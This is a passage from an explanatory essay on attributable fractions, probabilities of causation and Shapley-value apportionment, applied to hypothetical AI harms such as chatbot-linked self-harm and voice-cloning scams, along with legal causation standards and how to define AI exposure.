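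*Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* (Popova, Patra and Rehm, 2009) shows how much the attributable and avoidable fractions can differ. It attributes about 1.4 million hospital days in Canada in 2002 to tobacco, then models the effect of a 10% price rise, counselling, nicotine replacement and doctors' advice to quit. Together, the four measures would have saved 33,307 days, or 2.4% of the total. This estimate is optimistic because the model assumes immediate benefits, whereas former smokers continue to fall ill for years. A large attributable fraction therefore means that a cause does a lot of harm, but it is a poor guide to how much of that harm a particular rule would remove.

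### Exposures that prevent harm

If an exposure is protective, its relative risk is below 1 and the attributable fraction is negative. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 residents use a chatbot that halves their risk from 2% to 1%. The city has 180 cases instead of 200. The attributable fraction is −20/180, or −11.1%. The *prevented fraction* (PF) divides the same 20 cases by the 200 that would have occurred without the chatbot:

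$$PF = \frac{E[Y(0)]-E[Y]}{E[Y(0)]} = p(1-RR)$$

The result is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. For small effects, the two figures differ little apart from the sign. In *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI*, Webster (2022) considers large negative attributable fractions meaningless because they have no lower limit. If everyone used a product that prevented 90% of cases, the attributable fraction would be −900%. "Meaningless" is too strong, since −900% correctly means that nine cases were prevented for every one that still happened. But most readers would misunderstand it, and a prevented fraction of 90% is much clearer.

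Both figures are net, meaning that harm the exposure prevents offsets harm it causes. In Suzuki's hypothetical population, where the exposure harms some people and protects others, the attributable fraction is only 8.5%, but 42% of the people who suffered harm would have avoided it without the exposure.

### Excess cases and etiologic cases

In a hypothetical example, 200 of 1,000 exposed people become cases within a year, as do 100 of 1,000 comparable unexposed people. Without the exposure, the first group would have had about 100 cases. The other 100 of its 200 cases are excess cases, so the *excess fraction* among the exposed is 50%.

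The exposure may also have contributed to some or all of the remaining 100 cases by bringing forward harm that would have occurred later in the year anyway. The *etiologic fraction* includes such cases, so it could be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

*Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) makes this argument with the example of soldiers who had been near a nuclear test. Suppose 24 of them develop leukaemia within 20 years, when 18 cases would be expected without the radiation. The excess fraction is 25%. If the radiation caused mutations in six men and did not affect the others, the etiologic fraction is also 25%. If it made every case occur five years earlier, the etiologic fraction is 100%. Telling these possibilities apart requires knowledge of the biology, because the number of cases is the same in both and a larger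 study would not help.

An excess fraction has a definite meaning only when the period is stated, and over a long enough period it can be far below the etiologic fraction. Greenland and Robins consider Americans born in 1860 who caught rabies and developed symptoms. Rabies killed all of them, so its etiologic fraction is 100%. But all of them would have died within 120 years of infection anyway, so over that period the excess fraction is zero.

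The etiologic fraction has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't measure how much time the exposure took away. Greenland and Robins compare Tay-Sachs disease, which kills in early childhood, with Huntington's disease, which people usually live with well into adulthood. Both have etiologic fractions near 100% as causes of death among the people who have them. The two diseases would differ in years of life lost, and researchers can estimate the average loss without knowing the biology if they have a good comparison group.

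A health agency planning services or a regulator weighing a ban usually needs the excess fraction, because it gives the change in the number of cases over the period. A person who wants to know whether a product harmed her is asking about the etiologic fraction. The names can be confusing because Miettinen used "etiologic fraction" for the quantity in his formula, which is actually the excess fraction.

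### From a population figure to one lawsuit

In an American civil suit, the plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant's product more likely than not caused the harm, which means a probability above 50%. Courts have sometimes taken that probability from epidemiology, reasoning that if the plaintiff is a typical exposed case, the chance that the exposure caused the harm is $(RR-1)/RR$, where $RR$ is the relative risk. That chance exceeds 50% when $RR$ exceeds 2.

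Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a post on a lawyer's blog, collects examples. In *Cook v. United States* (1982), a federal court in California applied this reasoning to people who had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a swine flu vaccination. In 2009 a federal appeals court held that Texas law requires a doubling of the risk, as Tortini notes elsewhere. Other courts have resisted, including an appeals court that in 1999 rejected a trial court's "doubling dose" analysis in the litigation over the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

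Under this rule, outcomes change abruptly at a relative risk of 2. With a relative risk of 2.1, an exposed group might have 210 cases, 110 of them in excess, and all 210 people could win. With a relative risk of 1.9, it would have 190 cases, 90 of them in excess, and nobody could win on the statistics alone. Greenland and Robins discuss a proposal from the 1980s to pay every exposed case a share of full compensation equal to the attributable fraction. This removes the abrupt change, but it still pays too little if the exposure contributed to more cases than the excess.

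A relative risk above 2 is good evidence for a plaintiff only if it is free of confounding. In the original teenage example, the crude relative risk was exactly 2 even though the chatbot had harmed nobody. If depression had been slightly more common among the users, the crude relative risk would have been above 2, and the chatbot would still have harmed nobody.

An exposure can be more likely than not to have caused a harm even when the relative risk is below 2. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking, explains that the formula gives only a lower bound on the probability of causation. At a relative risk of 1.5, the bound is 33%, so the actual probability could be 40% or 90%. Statistics alone can't settle which, so other evidence is needed. In a chatbot case, the transcript of the conversations might raise or lower the probability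 considerably.

The plaintiff may also differ from the average exposed person. The relative risk from using a chatbot might be 1.3 among all teenagers but 3 among those already thinking about suicide. The 1.3 figure would then be wrong for a plaintiff in the second group.

Tortini defends the doubling rule on the grounds that the plaintiff bears the burden of proof and that objections about hidden harm are speculative until someone produces evidence of it. Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) suggests that if an exposure makes a disease appear sooner, researchers can calculate relative risks for separate periods after exposure.

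The point about the burden of proof is sound, because a plaintiff whose only evidence is a relative risk of 1.5 has not shown that causation is more likely than not. But analyzing each period separately doesn't always reveal that an exposure accelerated harm. Greenland and Robins describe an exposure that halves everyone's remaining life in a population with a constant death rate. The exposed then die at twice the rate of the unexposed in every period, however short the periods are. The formula gives a 50% probability of causation, so every plaintiff would narrowly lose, even though the exposure shortened all their lives.

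### The Tian–Pearl bounds

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that dates from 2000, worked out exactly how much group data can reveal about a single case. Their *probability of necessity* (PN) is the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the exposure, given that the person was exposed and came to harm. Let $r_1$ be the risk among the exposed and $r_0$ the risk among the unexposed. Without confounding,

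$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{1}{RR}\right) \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \min\left(1,\; \frac{1-r_0}{r_1}\right)$$

For the group with 200 cases against 100, the lower bound is 50%. The formula for the upper bound gives 0.9/0.2, which is more than 1, so the upper bound is 100%. It drops below 100% only for very common harms. With risks of 80% and 40%, for example, PN lies between 50% and 75%. For self-harm, large fraud losses and serious crashes, the upper bound will nearly always be 100%, which doesn't help a defendant.

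This range looks the same as that of the etiologic fraction, but it arises for a different reason. Tian and Pearl consider only whether the harm occurs, so an exposure that merely makes it happen earlier within the period does not count as a cause. The uncertainty arises because we cannot tell from group totals how many people an exposure protects while it harms others. Here it could have caused all 200 cases and protected another 100 people. If it never protects anyone, PN is exactly 50%. Epidemiologists often assume this and call it "no prevention". The assumption is plausible for asbestos but hardly for chatbots, since some users say a chatbot helped them through a crisis.

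Confounding requires a correction. Under the no-prevention assumption, Tian and Pearl add a second term to the usual formula:

$$PN = \frac{RR-1}{RR} + \frac{r_0 - E[Y(0)]}{P(\text{exposed and harmed})}$$

In the original teenage example, the first term is 50%. The non-users' risk was 1.5%, 1.8% of all the teenagers would have harmed themselves without chatbots, and 0.6% of all the teenagers were daily users who harmed themselves, so the second term is (1.5 − 1.8)/0.6, or −50%. The sum is zero, which is correct because the chatbot in that example was harmless.

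The correction requires $E[Y(0)]$, and the best source for it is a randomised trial. Tian and Pearl use an imaginary lawsuit over a painkiller to show what we can learn by combining a trial with ordinary records. In the records, half of 2,000 patients choose the drug. Two of them die, compared with 28 of those who avoid it. In the trial, the death rate is 16 per 1,000 with the drug and 14 per 1,000 without it. The manufacturer points to the trial, which on its own gives an excess fraction of only 12.5%.

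But the trial also implies that 28 of the 2,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The patients who avoided it account for all 28 of those deaths, so neither of the two users who died would have died without it, and PN is 100%. The terminally ill patients had all avoided the drug, which the trial alone could not show.

Tian and Pearl concede that they contrived these numbers, and small changes in them can alter the conclusion. If the trial had found 15 deaths per 1,000 without the drug instead of 14, the lower bound would have fallen from 100% to zero. The trial and the records must also describe the same population. A chatbot trial in adult volunteers, for example, would be a poor match for records of teenage users.

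*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives tighter bounds for studies that record people's other characteristics. Suppose that half of each group of 1,000 are lonely. The lonely have 170 cases with the exposure and 60 without it, while the rest have 30 with it and 40 without it. At least 110 of the 170 exposed lonely cases would not have occurred without the exposure, so the lower bound rises to 65% for a lonely plaintiff. It rises from 50% to 55% for exposed cases overall and falls to zero for a plaintiff who was not lonely. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens the bounds by using partial knowledge of how the causes are connected to rule out some possibilities that the data leave open.

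## Why the shares can add up to more than 100 percent

Of the 100 scam losses in the earlier example, 40 needed both a cloned voice and leaked data, 20 needed a cloned voice and an isolated victim, 25 needed leaked data and an isolated victim, and 15 needed none of these. The attributable fraction is therefore 60% for cloned voices, 65% for leaked data and 45% for isolation. Removing all three causes would prevent only 85 losses, but the fractions add up to 170% because each of those losses needed two causes and is counted under both.

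All of these numbers are correct. A loss that needed both a cloned voice and leaked data would not have occurred if either had been missing, so it counts toward both fractions. Each of the 85 losses needed two of the three causes, so each is counted twice, which gives 170. Each fraction compares the actual world with a different hypothetical one, in which a single cause is missing and everything else stays the same, so the fractions are not parts of one total.

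Rothman and Greenland show the same thing with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer. Each year there is 1 case per 100,000 people who neither smoke nor drink, 4 among those who only smoke, 3 among those who only drink and 12 among those who do both. If the people who do both had not smoked, they would have had 3 cases instead of 12, so 75% of their cases are attributable to smoking. If they had not drunk, they would have had 4, so 67% are attributable to alcohol. These two shares already add up to 142%. Since every case has many more causes than these two, Rothman and Greenland conclude that the sum over all causes has "no upper limit".

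Subtracting the shares of other causes from 100% does not give the share of the remaining cause. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed in an unpublished paper that up to 40% of cancer was due to exposures at work. Critics replied that smoking, diet and alcohol already accounted for so much cancer that far less than 40% was left. The estimate may well have been too high, but the critics could not show that by subtraction, because an asbestos worker's lung cancer can be due to both asbestos and smoking. Similarly, if depression accounts for 60% of self-harm and bullying for 30%, chatbots could still account for more than 10%.

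Even experts who know that the shares can add up to more than 100 percent sometimes publish tables that suggest otherwise. Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, describes the best-known case, Richard Doll and Richard Peto's 1981 table of the causes of American cancer deaths. Their best estimates added up to 97 percent, although their text warned against presenting a neat balance sheet. When Peto republished the table in 1985 with nearly the same figures, he gave the total as "200 or more" and explained that the listed figures added up to about 100 only by coincidence.

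Krieger also criticises calculating the share of *variation* that each cause explains, a different method whose shares do add up to 100%. Each share depends on how much the cause differs between people. Krieger quotes the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose's observation that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, lung cancer would look like a genetic disease. Smoking would explain none of the variation even though it caused most of the deaths. Similarly, if every teenager used the same chatbot for the same amount of time, chatbot use would explain none of the differences in self-harm between teenagers, however much harm it did.

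### Removing causes one after another

One way to get shares that add up to 85 is to remove the causes in sequence and credit each with the losses that its removal newly prevents. Epidemiologists call the results *sequential attributable fractions*. If $v(S)$ is the share of cases that would not occur without any of the causes in a set $S$, the sequential fraction for a further cause $j$ is

$$v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)$$

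The scam example has six possible orders.

| Order of removal | Cloned voice | Leaked data | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice, data, isolation | 60 | 25 | 0 |
| Voice, isolation, data | 60 | 0 | 25 |
| Data, voice, isolation | 20 | 65 | 0 |
| Data, isolation, voice | 0 | 65 | 20 |
| Isolation, voice, data | 40 | 0 | 45 |
| Isolation, data, voice | 0 | 40 | 45 |
| Average | 30 | 32.5 | 22.5 |

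Every row adds up to 85, but the credit for the cloned voice ranges from 0 to 60. The last cause removed always gets no credit, because removing the other two has already broken every pie that contains it.

The order matters less when there is a good reason to choose one. If the city has already secured its residents' data, a ban on voice cloning would prevent 20 further losses, and the earlier figure of 60 no longer applies. Without such a reason, an analyst can give a cause a larger share by putting it first. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (Mason and Tu, 2008) cites a calculation in which smoking accounted for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and dust at work together accounted for 51.2%. Dust was therefore assigned 10%, but it might have been assigned much more if it had come first.

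Mason and Tu recommend attributing cases to causes in the order the causes act. Smoking in pregnancy can lead to low birth weight, which can lead to mild intellectual disability, so they would count smoking first and attribute to low birth weight only the cases that remain. This is a reasonable way to describe how a harm develops but a poor basis for blame, because it assigns to the earliest cause all the cases that also needed a later one.

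When one cause acts through another, removing the first also removes some of the second. Suppose that in 10 of the 25 losses involving leaked data and isolation, criminals had obtained the data with AI-written emails. Removing voice cloning alone would still prevent 60 losses, but removing AI would prevent 70. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* estimates such indirect effects for ten causes of stroke, using interviews with patients and healthy people in 32 countries. The average share attributed to physical inactivity rose from 16.5% to 19.5% when the calculation included its effects on blood pressure, weight and other later causes. These figures depend on an assumed diagram of which causes affect which, and some arrows may point the wrong way. For example, people with heart trouble may drink less because of their diagnosis.

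### Averaging over every order

The last row of the table averages the six orders, which gives 30 losses to the cloned voice, 32.5 to leaked data and 22.5 to isolation. Epidemiologists call these *average attributable fractions*. The same rule is known in game theory as the *Shapley value*, a way to divide what a group achieves among its members. For $n$ causes, which together form the set $N$, the share of cause $j$ is

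$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the causes in $S$ come before $j$. The cloned voice comes first in a third of the orders, second after leaked data in a sixth, second after isolation in a sixth, and last in a third. Its share is therefore 60/3 + 20/6 + 40/6 + 0/3 = 30.

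Dividing each loss equally among the causes it needed gives the same answer more quickly. The voice gets half of the 40 losses it shares with leaked data and half of the 20 it shares with isolation. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) proves that the two methods agree for any number of factors. Researchers in that field had previously shown this for up to four factors and conjectured it for more. The paper also notes a practical obstacle, which is that a full analysis of $n$ factors needs results for all $2^n$ combinations. That means 8 for three causes and 1,024 for ten. The stroke study therefore averaged 10,000 randomly chosen orders out of more than 3.6 million. Its ten shares add up to 88.6%, and the largest is high blood pressure at 23%.

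The case for the Shapley value is that no other rule has all four of the following properties. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sets them out to divide the risk of an extreme event among the actions of many interacting agents. First, the shares add up to the total. Second, two causes that make the same difference in every context get equal shares. Third, a cause that never makes a difference gets nothing. Fourth, if a harm is the sum of two others, such as losses in spring and losses in autumn, each cause's share of the whole is the sum of its shares of the parts.

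But the resulting number is hard to interpret. No order of removal credits the voice with 30 losses, and the voice helped to cause 60. Fuchs and Berger (2004), in *Quantifying The Proportion Of Cases Attributable To An Exposure*, object that neither ordinary nor average attributable fractions give the proportion of cases an exposure caused. Mason and Tu quote a criticism by Rowe and colleagues that the scenarios behind the average are unrealistic because they eliminate one cause completely while the others stay fixed. That criticism also applies to ordinary attributable fractions, but an ordinary fraction describes one scenario, while the Shapley value averages several.

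A more serious problem is that the shares depend on which causes the analyst lists. All 100 losses also needed a bank that let the payment through. If the analyst adds the bank as a fourth cause, each loss that involved a cloned voice has three causes instead of two, and the voice's share falls from 30% to 20%, though the scams are the same. The ordinary fraction for the voice is 60% whether or not the bank is listed.

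### Reporting the combinations

Another option is to leave the joint cases undivided. Lee and Wu propose *causal pie weights*, which give the share of cases due to each kind of pie. In the scam example, the weights are 40%, 20%, 25% and 15%, the four rows of the original table. They add up to 100%, and adding the two weights that include the voice gives the effect of removing it.

With real data, Lee and Wu calculate the weights from rates. Let $R_{00}$ be the rate among people with neither of two exposures, $R_{10}$ and $R_{01}$ the rates among people with only one, $R_{11}$ the rate among people with both, and $R$ the rate in the whole population. If $p_{11}$ is the share of people with both exposures, the weight of pies that need both is

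$$\frac{p_{11}\,(R_{11}-R_{10}-R_{01}+R_{00})}{R}$$

The bracketed term measures how much higher the rate is among people with both exposures than it would be if the two separate effects added. The formula is valid only under certain assumptions, including that neither exposure ever protects anyone.

Lee and Wu apply the method to deaths from oral cancer among men in Taiwan. Compared with men who neither smoke nor chew betel quid, a stimulant made from areca nut, men who only smoke have 2.09 times the death rate, men who only chew have 3.81 times and men who do both have 9.49 times. If the separate effects simply added up, men who do both would have 4.90 times the rate. Since 17% of men do both, pies that include both habits account for 27.1% of the deaths. Pies that include smoking but not betel account for 19.7%, those that include betel but not smoking for 18.5% and other causes for 34.7%.

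Removing betel quid would prevent 45.6% of the deaths, because the pies that need both habits would also be incomplete. A health official who saw only the 18.5% might give it too low a priority. Removing smoking would prevent 46.8%. These two fractions add up to 92.4%, although removing both habits would prevent only 65.3% of deaths. Causes can therefore overlap even when their fractions add up to less than 100%.

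Pie weights keep information that the Shapley value loses by averaging, but, as Lee and Wu acknowledge, they don't settle how to divide shared harm among the causes. They also become harder to use as the number of causes grows. Five causes can form 31 combinations, and estimating their weights properly requires rates for people with each combination of exposures.

### The product formula

Researchers often have a separate attributable fraction for each cause and no data on combinations. Many then estimate the joint fraction as

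$$AF_{joint}=1-\prod_i (1-AF_i)$$

The formula treats each removal as preventing a fixed percentage of the remaining cases. In the scam example, removing the voice leaves 40 of the 100 losses. Under the formula, removing leaked data then prevents 65% of those, leaving 14, and removing isolation prevents 45% of the 14, leaving 7.7. This gives a joint fraction of 92.3% instead of the correct 85%. The second step is nearly right, since 15 losses actually remain after it. The error comes from the third step, because none of those 15 losses depended on the victim being isolated.

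Lee and Wu show that the formula holds if people's exposures to the causes are independent and the causes multiply each other's effects, meaning that each cause raises the risk by the same factor whatever other causes are present. In Rothman and Greenland's example, smoking quadruples the rate with or without alcohol, and drinking triples it with or without smoking. For people who do both, the formula gives 1 − 0.25 × 0.333, or 91.7%, which is correct because they would have had 1 case instead of 12 if they had done neither.

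In the scam example, the effects of the causes on risk do not multiply. A cloned voice adds nothing to the risk of someone whose data are safe and who has a friend to consult, but it adds a great deal for someone whose data have leaked. The causes would probably not be independent either, because scammers would aim most of their cloned-voice calls at people whose data had leaked.

The product formula also gives too high a result for the Taiwanese data, combining 46.8% and 45.6% into a joint fraction of 71%, about six points too high. In those data, 17% of men both smoke and chew, compared with about 10% if the two habits were independent. *Incident type 2 diabetes attributable to suboptimal diet in 184 countries* uses the same formula to combine dietary factors. It notes that correlated habits may lead to overestimates, but cites other studies of whole diets to argue that its results are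 reasonable. Combining fractions for chatbot use, poor sleep and loneliness would require a similar check, since the same people often have all three.

### Sums inflated by the wrong formula

Some sums are too high because of an error. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* presents a case in which two exposures never occur in the same person, yet their separate fractions don't add up to their joint fraction. One exposure affects 20% of people and has a relative risk of 2, and the other affects 30% and has a relative risk of 3. Levin's formula gives 0.167 for the first and 0.375 for the second, a total of 0.542, but the joint fraction is 0.444. The commentary treats this as a general property of attributable fractions.

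Counting cases gives a different result. Imagine 10,000 people and a 1% risk for those with neither exposure.

| Group | People | Cases | Cases without the exposure | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither exposure | 5,000 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| First exposure | 2,000 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Second exposure | 3,000 | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 10,000 | 180 | 100 | 80 |

The first exposure accounts for 20 of the 180 cases, or 0.111, and the second for 60, or 0.333. These shares add up to 0.444, and no case is counted twice because nobody has both exposures.

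The error lies in the relative risks that went into Levin's formula. Both compare exposed people with people who have neither exposure, whereas the formula assumes that everyone outside the exposed group has that same low risk. For the first exposure, it therefore puts the average risk in the population at 1.2 times the low risk. The true figure is 1.8 times, because 3,000 of the other people have the second exposure. The denominator is too small and the fraction too large. A stratified formula that Mason and Tu describe avoids this by using the same denominator for every group:

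$$AF_i=\frac{p_i(RR_i-1)}{1+\sum_k p_k(RR_k-1)}$$

With these numbers it gives 0.2/1.8 and 0.6/1.8, the same as the count. Miettinen's formula also works, because it uses the actual proportion of cases with each exposure.

An analyst could easily repeat this mistake with studies of rival chatbots. Suppose one team compares users of a companion app with people who use no chatbot, and another team does the same for users of a general assistant. If the analyst puts each relative risk into Levin's formula, both fractions will be too large, even if no one uses both products.

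The shares can add up to more than 100 percent even when they are calculated correctly. Mason and Tu describe a study by Coughlin and colleagues of astrocytoma, a brain tumour, in children. After each factor was adjusted for the other, the attributable fraction was 0.558 for birth weight and 0.521 for the mother's consumption of processed lunch meat. These add up to 1.079, but the joint fraction was 0.791. Adjustment removes confounding, but a case that needed both causes would still be prevented by removing either one, so it counts toward both fractions.

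### Developers, deployers and platforms

The same overlap arises among the companies behind one AI product. Suppose a developer trained the voice-cloning model in the scam example, a deployer sold an app built on it, and a telephone platform carried the calls. The developer could have made the model refuse to copy a voice without the speaker's consent, the deployer could have checked its customers' identities, and the platform could have blocked the scammers' numbers. If each measure would have stopped all 60 losses, each company's failure has an attributable fraction of 60%. The three fractions add up to 180% because each counts the same 60 losses.

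Any of the three can truthfully say that either of the others could have prevented every loss. This does not reduce its own share, because the losses would not have occurred if it had acted. The overlap helps regulators, since one effective safeguard is enough. Popova and colleagues likewise point out that when several causes contribute to the same cases of a disease, health agencies can choose whichever intervention is cheapest or easiest to provide.

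Real safeguards miss some scams, so adding a second one usually helps. If each stopped half the scams it faced, independently of the others, one would prevent 30 of the 60 losses, two would prevent 45 and all three would prevent 52.5. The product formula is correct here because the safeguards work independently. If the same skilled scammers got past all three, the second and third safeguards would add little.

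Competing products produce the opposite problem, where the shares add up to less than 100 percent. Suppose that two companies sell interchangeable cloning apps and scammers would switch to the other if either closed. Removing one app prevents no losses, but removing both prevents 60. Each company's individual fraction is therefore zero, and each can truthfully claim that withdrawing its app would have changed nothing. The Shapley value assigns 30 losses to each company. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) argues that counterfactual credit leads to paradoxes when several parties are involved and that the Shapley value handles such cases better. This is persuasive for assigning responsibility, because a rule that holds nobody responsible for 60 losses is clearly inadequate. But a regulator who closed one app and expected 30 fewer losses would see no change.

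Treating companies as separate causes also changes the total assigned to AI. When the cloned voice counted as a single cause, its Shapley share was 30 losses. If the developer, the deployer and the platform each count as a cause, every loss that involved a cloned voice has four causes, and the three companies together get three quarters of 60, or 45. An analyst can instead keep the total at 30 and divide it among the companies, which gives each one 10. Both methods are defensible, so a company's share of the blame may depend on how many companies in the supply chain the analyst counts separately.

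### Budgets and liability

The best argument for additive shares is that the companies' payments should add up to what the victims lost. If the 60 victims lost $10,000 each, they lost $600,000 in total, but charging the developer, the deployer and the platform each for all the harm it could have prevented would raise $1.8 million. Some rule has to divide the $600,000 among the companies, and equal division is a reasonable default when all their failures were necessary for the harm.

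*Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* separates the choice of a rule for dividing responsibility from the facts the rule is applied to. Someone first decides how to split responsibility for each way two causes could have produced a harm. Each cause's final share is the average of its shares across those ways, weighted by how probable each way is given that the harm occurred. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a loss needed failures by both the developer and the deployer, and a 40% chance that it needed only the deployer's. If the companies split responsibility equally in joint cases, the developer's share is 30% and the deployer's is 70%. The data cannot show whether that equal split is fair. Under some rules they determine the average exactly, while under others they give only a range.

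Dividing the damages can also weaken the incentive to prevent harm. Suppose the developer could build a safeguard for $300,000 that would prevent all 60 losses. The safeguard would be worth building because it would save $600,000, and a developer liable for the full amount would build it. But if the developer has to pay only its third of the damages, or $200,000, paying is cheaper than prevention, unless the other companies help cover the cost of the safeguard.

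Additive shares are a worse guide to budgets. *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research* (Wang, 2026) examines a proposal to fund research on each disease in proportion to the suffering it causes. Such proposals usually rely on the Global Burden of Disease project, which attributes each death to exactly one disease or injury so that the shares add up to 100%. If someone dies with both HIV and tuberculosis, the project by convention counts an HIV death. A better antibiotic might have saved the same person, but the rule gives tuberculosis no share of the death. Wang also points out that eliminating malaria would not reduce total ill health by exactly malaria's share, since some of the people spared would develop diabetes or be hurt on the roads.

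In the scam example, a city that divided its prevention budget in proportion to the Shapley shares would spend about a quarter of it on reducing isolation. That spending would prevent no additional scam losses if the city's programmes against voice cloning and data leaks worked completely. If they worked only partly, the value of the isolation programme would depend on its cost and on which losses remained, and the Shapley shares don't include either.

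Frakt, Jha and Glied (2020), in *Pivoting from decomposing correlates to developing solutions*, accept shares that add up to 100% for ranking places by health, provided that users recognise the weights as value judgments. They reject such shares as a guide to policy, partly because the shares don't show how much of a cause anyone can change, and recommend evaluating interventions instead. They add that shares go out of date when new remedies appear. In the 1980s, analysts attributed AIDS deaths entirely to behaviour because medicine could do little. Now that effective drugs exist, an AIDS death is also partly a failure of the health system. A reliable detector of cloned voices would similarly change how scam losses are attributed. A telephone company that could not have prevented the losses before would become one of their causes if it chose not to use the detector.

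## Defining AI exposure and the world without it

Calculating an attributable fraction requires a definition of exposure and an estimate of how much harm would occur without it. Both are harder to settle for AI than for tobacco. Smokers know that they smoke, but someone who has never opened a chatbot may have an insurer that uses AI to decide claims. Chatbots also change every few months. The comparison world is harder to specify because "without AI" could mean many different worlds, whereas a world without cigarettes is easy to imagine.

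### Personal and ambient exposure

Parikh and colleagues borrow a distinction from air pollution research. Ambient exposure to a pollutant is its concentration in the shared air. Personal exposure is the amount one person takes in, which also depends on where they go and what they do. By analogy, *personal AI exposure* is direct, chosen use, such as asking a chatbot for health advice. *Ambient AI exposure* comes from AI that shapes people's surroundings whether or not they use it, such as algorithms that select the posts in a news feed, rank emergency patients by urgency or score credit applications.

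Air pollution varies from place to place, so researchers can compare cities to study its effects. A single model update can change ambient AI exposure for millions of people wherever they live, so researchers have fewer unaffected places to use for comparison.

The distinction fits fraud and road injuries less well. A cloned-voice call reaches a particular person who did not choose it, and a pedestrian does not choose to meet an automated car, so neither exposure is personal in the sense of chosen use. Neither is much like a shared atmosphere either. For these harms, counting calls received or miles driven is more practical. The line can blur even for feeds, as Parikh and colleagues acknowledge. Someone scrolling through health posts has chosen to read them, but an algorithm selects which ones appear.

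Chosen use also varies too much for a yes-or-no question to capture. Parikh and colleagues propose five dimensions.

| Dimension | What a study would record |
|---|---|
| Access | Devices, internet connection and technical skill |
| Tools | Which AI systems the person uses, and through which apps |
| Intensity | How often and how long, and whether use is growing |
| Purpose | Schoolwork, health advice, emotional support, entertainment |
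| Dependency | How far the person relies on the AI |

They would also record local regulations, the platform's rules and the model's properties, because two chatbots that look identical may have different safety filters.

People who are heavily exposed on one of these dimensions may not be on another. In the survey that Parikh and colleagues analyse, 73% of American adults without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a degree. Health-related use varied by race and ethnicity, with 30% of Black adults reporting it, compared with 16% of White adults and 9% of Hispanic adults, though some of these groups were small. A harm caused by long hours of use would therefore affect different people from a harm caused by bad medical advice.

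Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, show that recording only time spent misses important differences in AI exposure. They made five versions of one language model, with manners ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or UK policy. Although everyone had the same schedule, people who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on a 100-point scale of reliance than people who discussed policy, and users of the warm versions scored 2.7 points higher than users of the cold ones. Attachment was greatest with the moderately warm version, not the warmest. Researchers who assumed that attachment rose steadily with warmth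 would have missed that peak.

### Exposure, confounder, mediator or effect modifier

AI can be a confounder in a study of another exposure. In research on social media and depression, the exposure may be hours spent on a platform, while a recommendation algorithm influences both how long people stay and what they see. Parikh and colleagues treat the algorithm as a potential confounder. A researcher who ignores it may attribute the effects of particular content to time online.

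AI can also be a *mediator*, a step through which another cause acts. Income determines which AI tools people can afford, the tools affect the health information they get, and that information affects their decisions. A researcher estimating the whole effect of income should not adjust for AI use, because doing so would remove the part that passes through AI.

Whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator depends on the question. Suppose lonely teenagers turn to a chatbot that encourages self-harm. In a study of the chatbot's effect, loneliness is a confounder, and the analysis needs to adjust for it. In a study of the effect of loneliness, chatbot use is a mediator, and adjusting for it would make loneliness look less harmful than it is.

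Finally, AI can be an *effect modifier*, which changes the size of another cause's effect. Parikh and colleagues hypothesize that good AI support might reduce the effect of a doctor's inexperience on diagnosis. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from a Norwegian trial, which followed 13 doctors through 5,013 bowel examinations before, during and after they used software that highlights possible polyps. With the software, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% to 39.5% among the less experienced doctors, but did not change significantly among the experienced ones. The benefit of AI thus seems to depend on experience, although the two groups had only seven and six doctors.

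### When one person's AI use affects another

The usual formulas assume that each person has one definite outcome with the exposure and one without it, which statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption. Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell (2012) explain in *Extending the sufficient component cause model* that a person's outcome must not depend on other people's exposure or on how that person came to be exposed. Both conditions are hard to meet when the exposure is AI.

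*Interference* is an effect of one person's exposure on another person. Schwartz and colleagues imagine a trial in which some people ride bicycles to lose weight. A few members of the comparison group take up running after noticing how well the cyclists look. They lose weight too, so cycling appears less effective than it is.

Suppose that half of a city's 10,000 teenagers use a chatbot that gives some of them harmful ideas, which they pass on to friends. Without the chatbot, 2% of the teenagers would harm themselves in a year. With it, 3% of users and 2.4% of non-users do. There are 150 + 120 = 270 cases instead of 200, so the attributable fraction is 70/270, or 26%. A researcher who compares users with non-users finds a relative risk of 1.25 and attributes 30 cases to the chatbot, or 11%. The researcher misses the other 40 cases because the chatbot also raised the rate of self-harm among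 non-users.

Buchanan, in *Causal Inference and Networks 1*, a set of lecture slides, gives names to the parts of such an effect. In percentage points, they are

$$\underbrace{(3.0-2.4)}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{(2.4-2.0)}_{\text{indirect}}=\underbrace{(3.0-2.0)}_{\text{total}}$$

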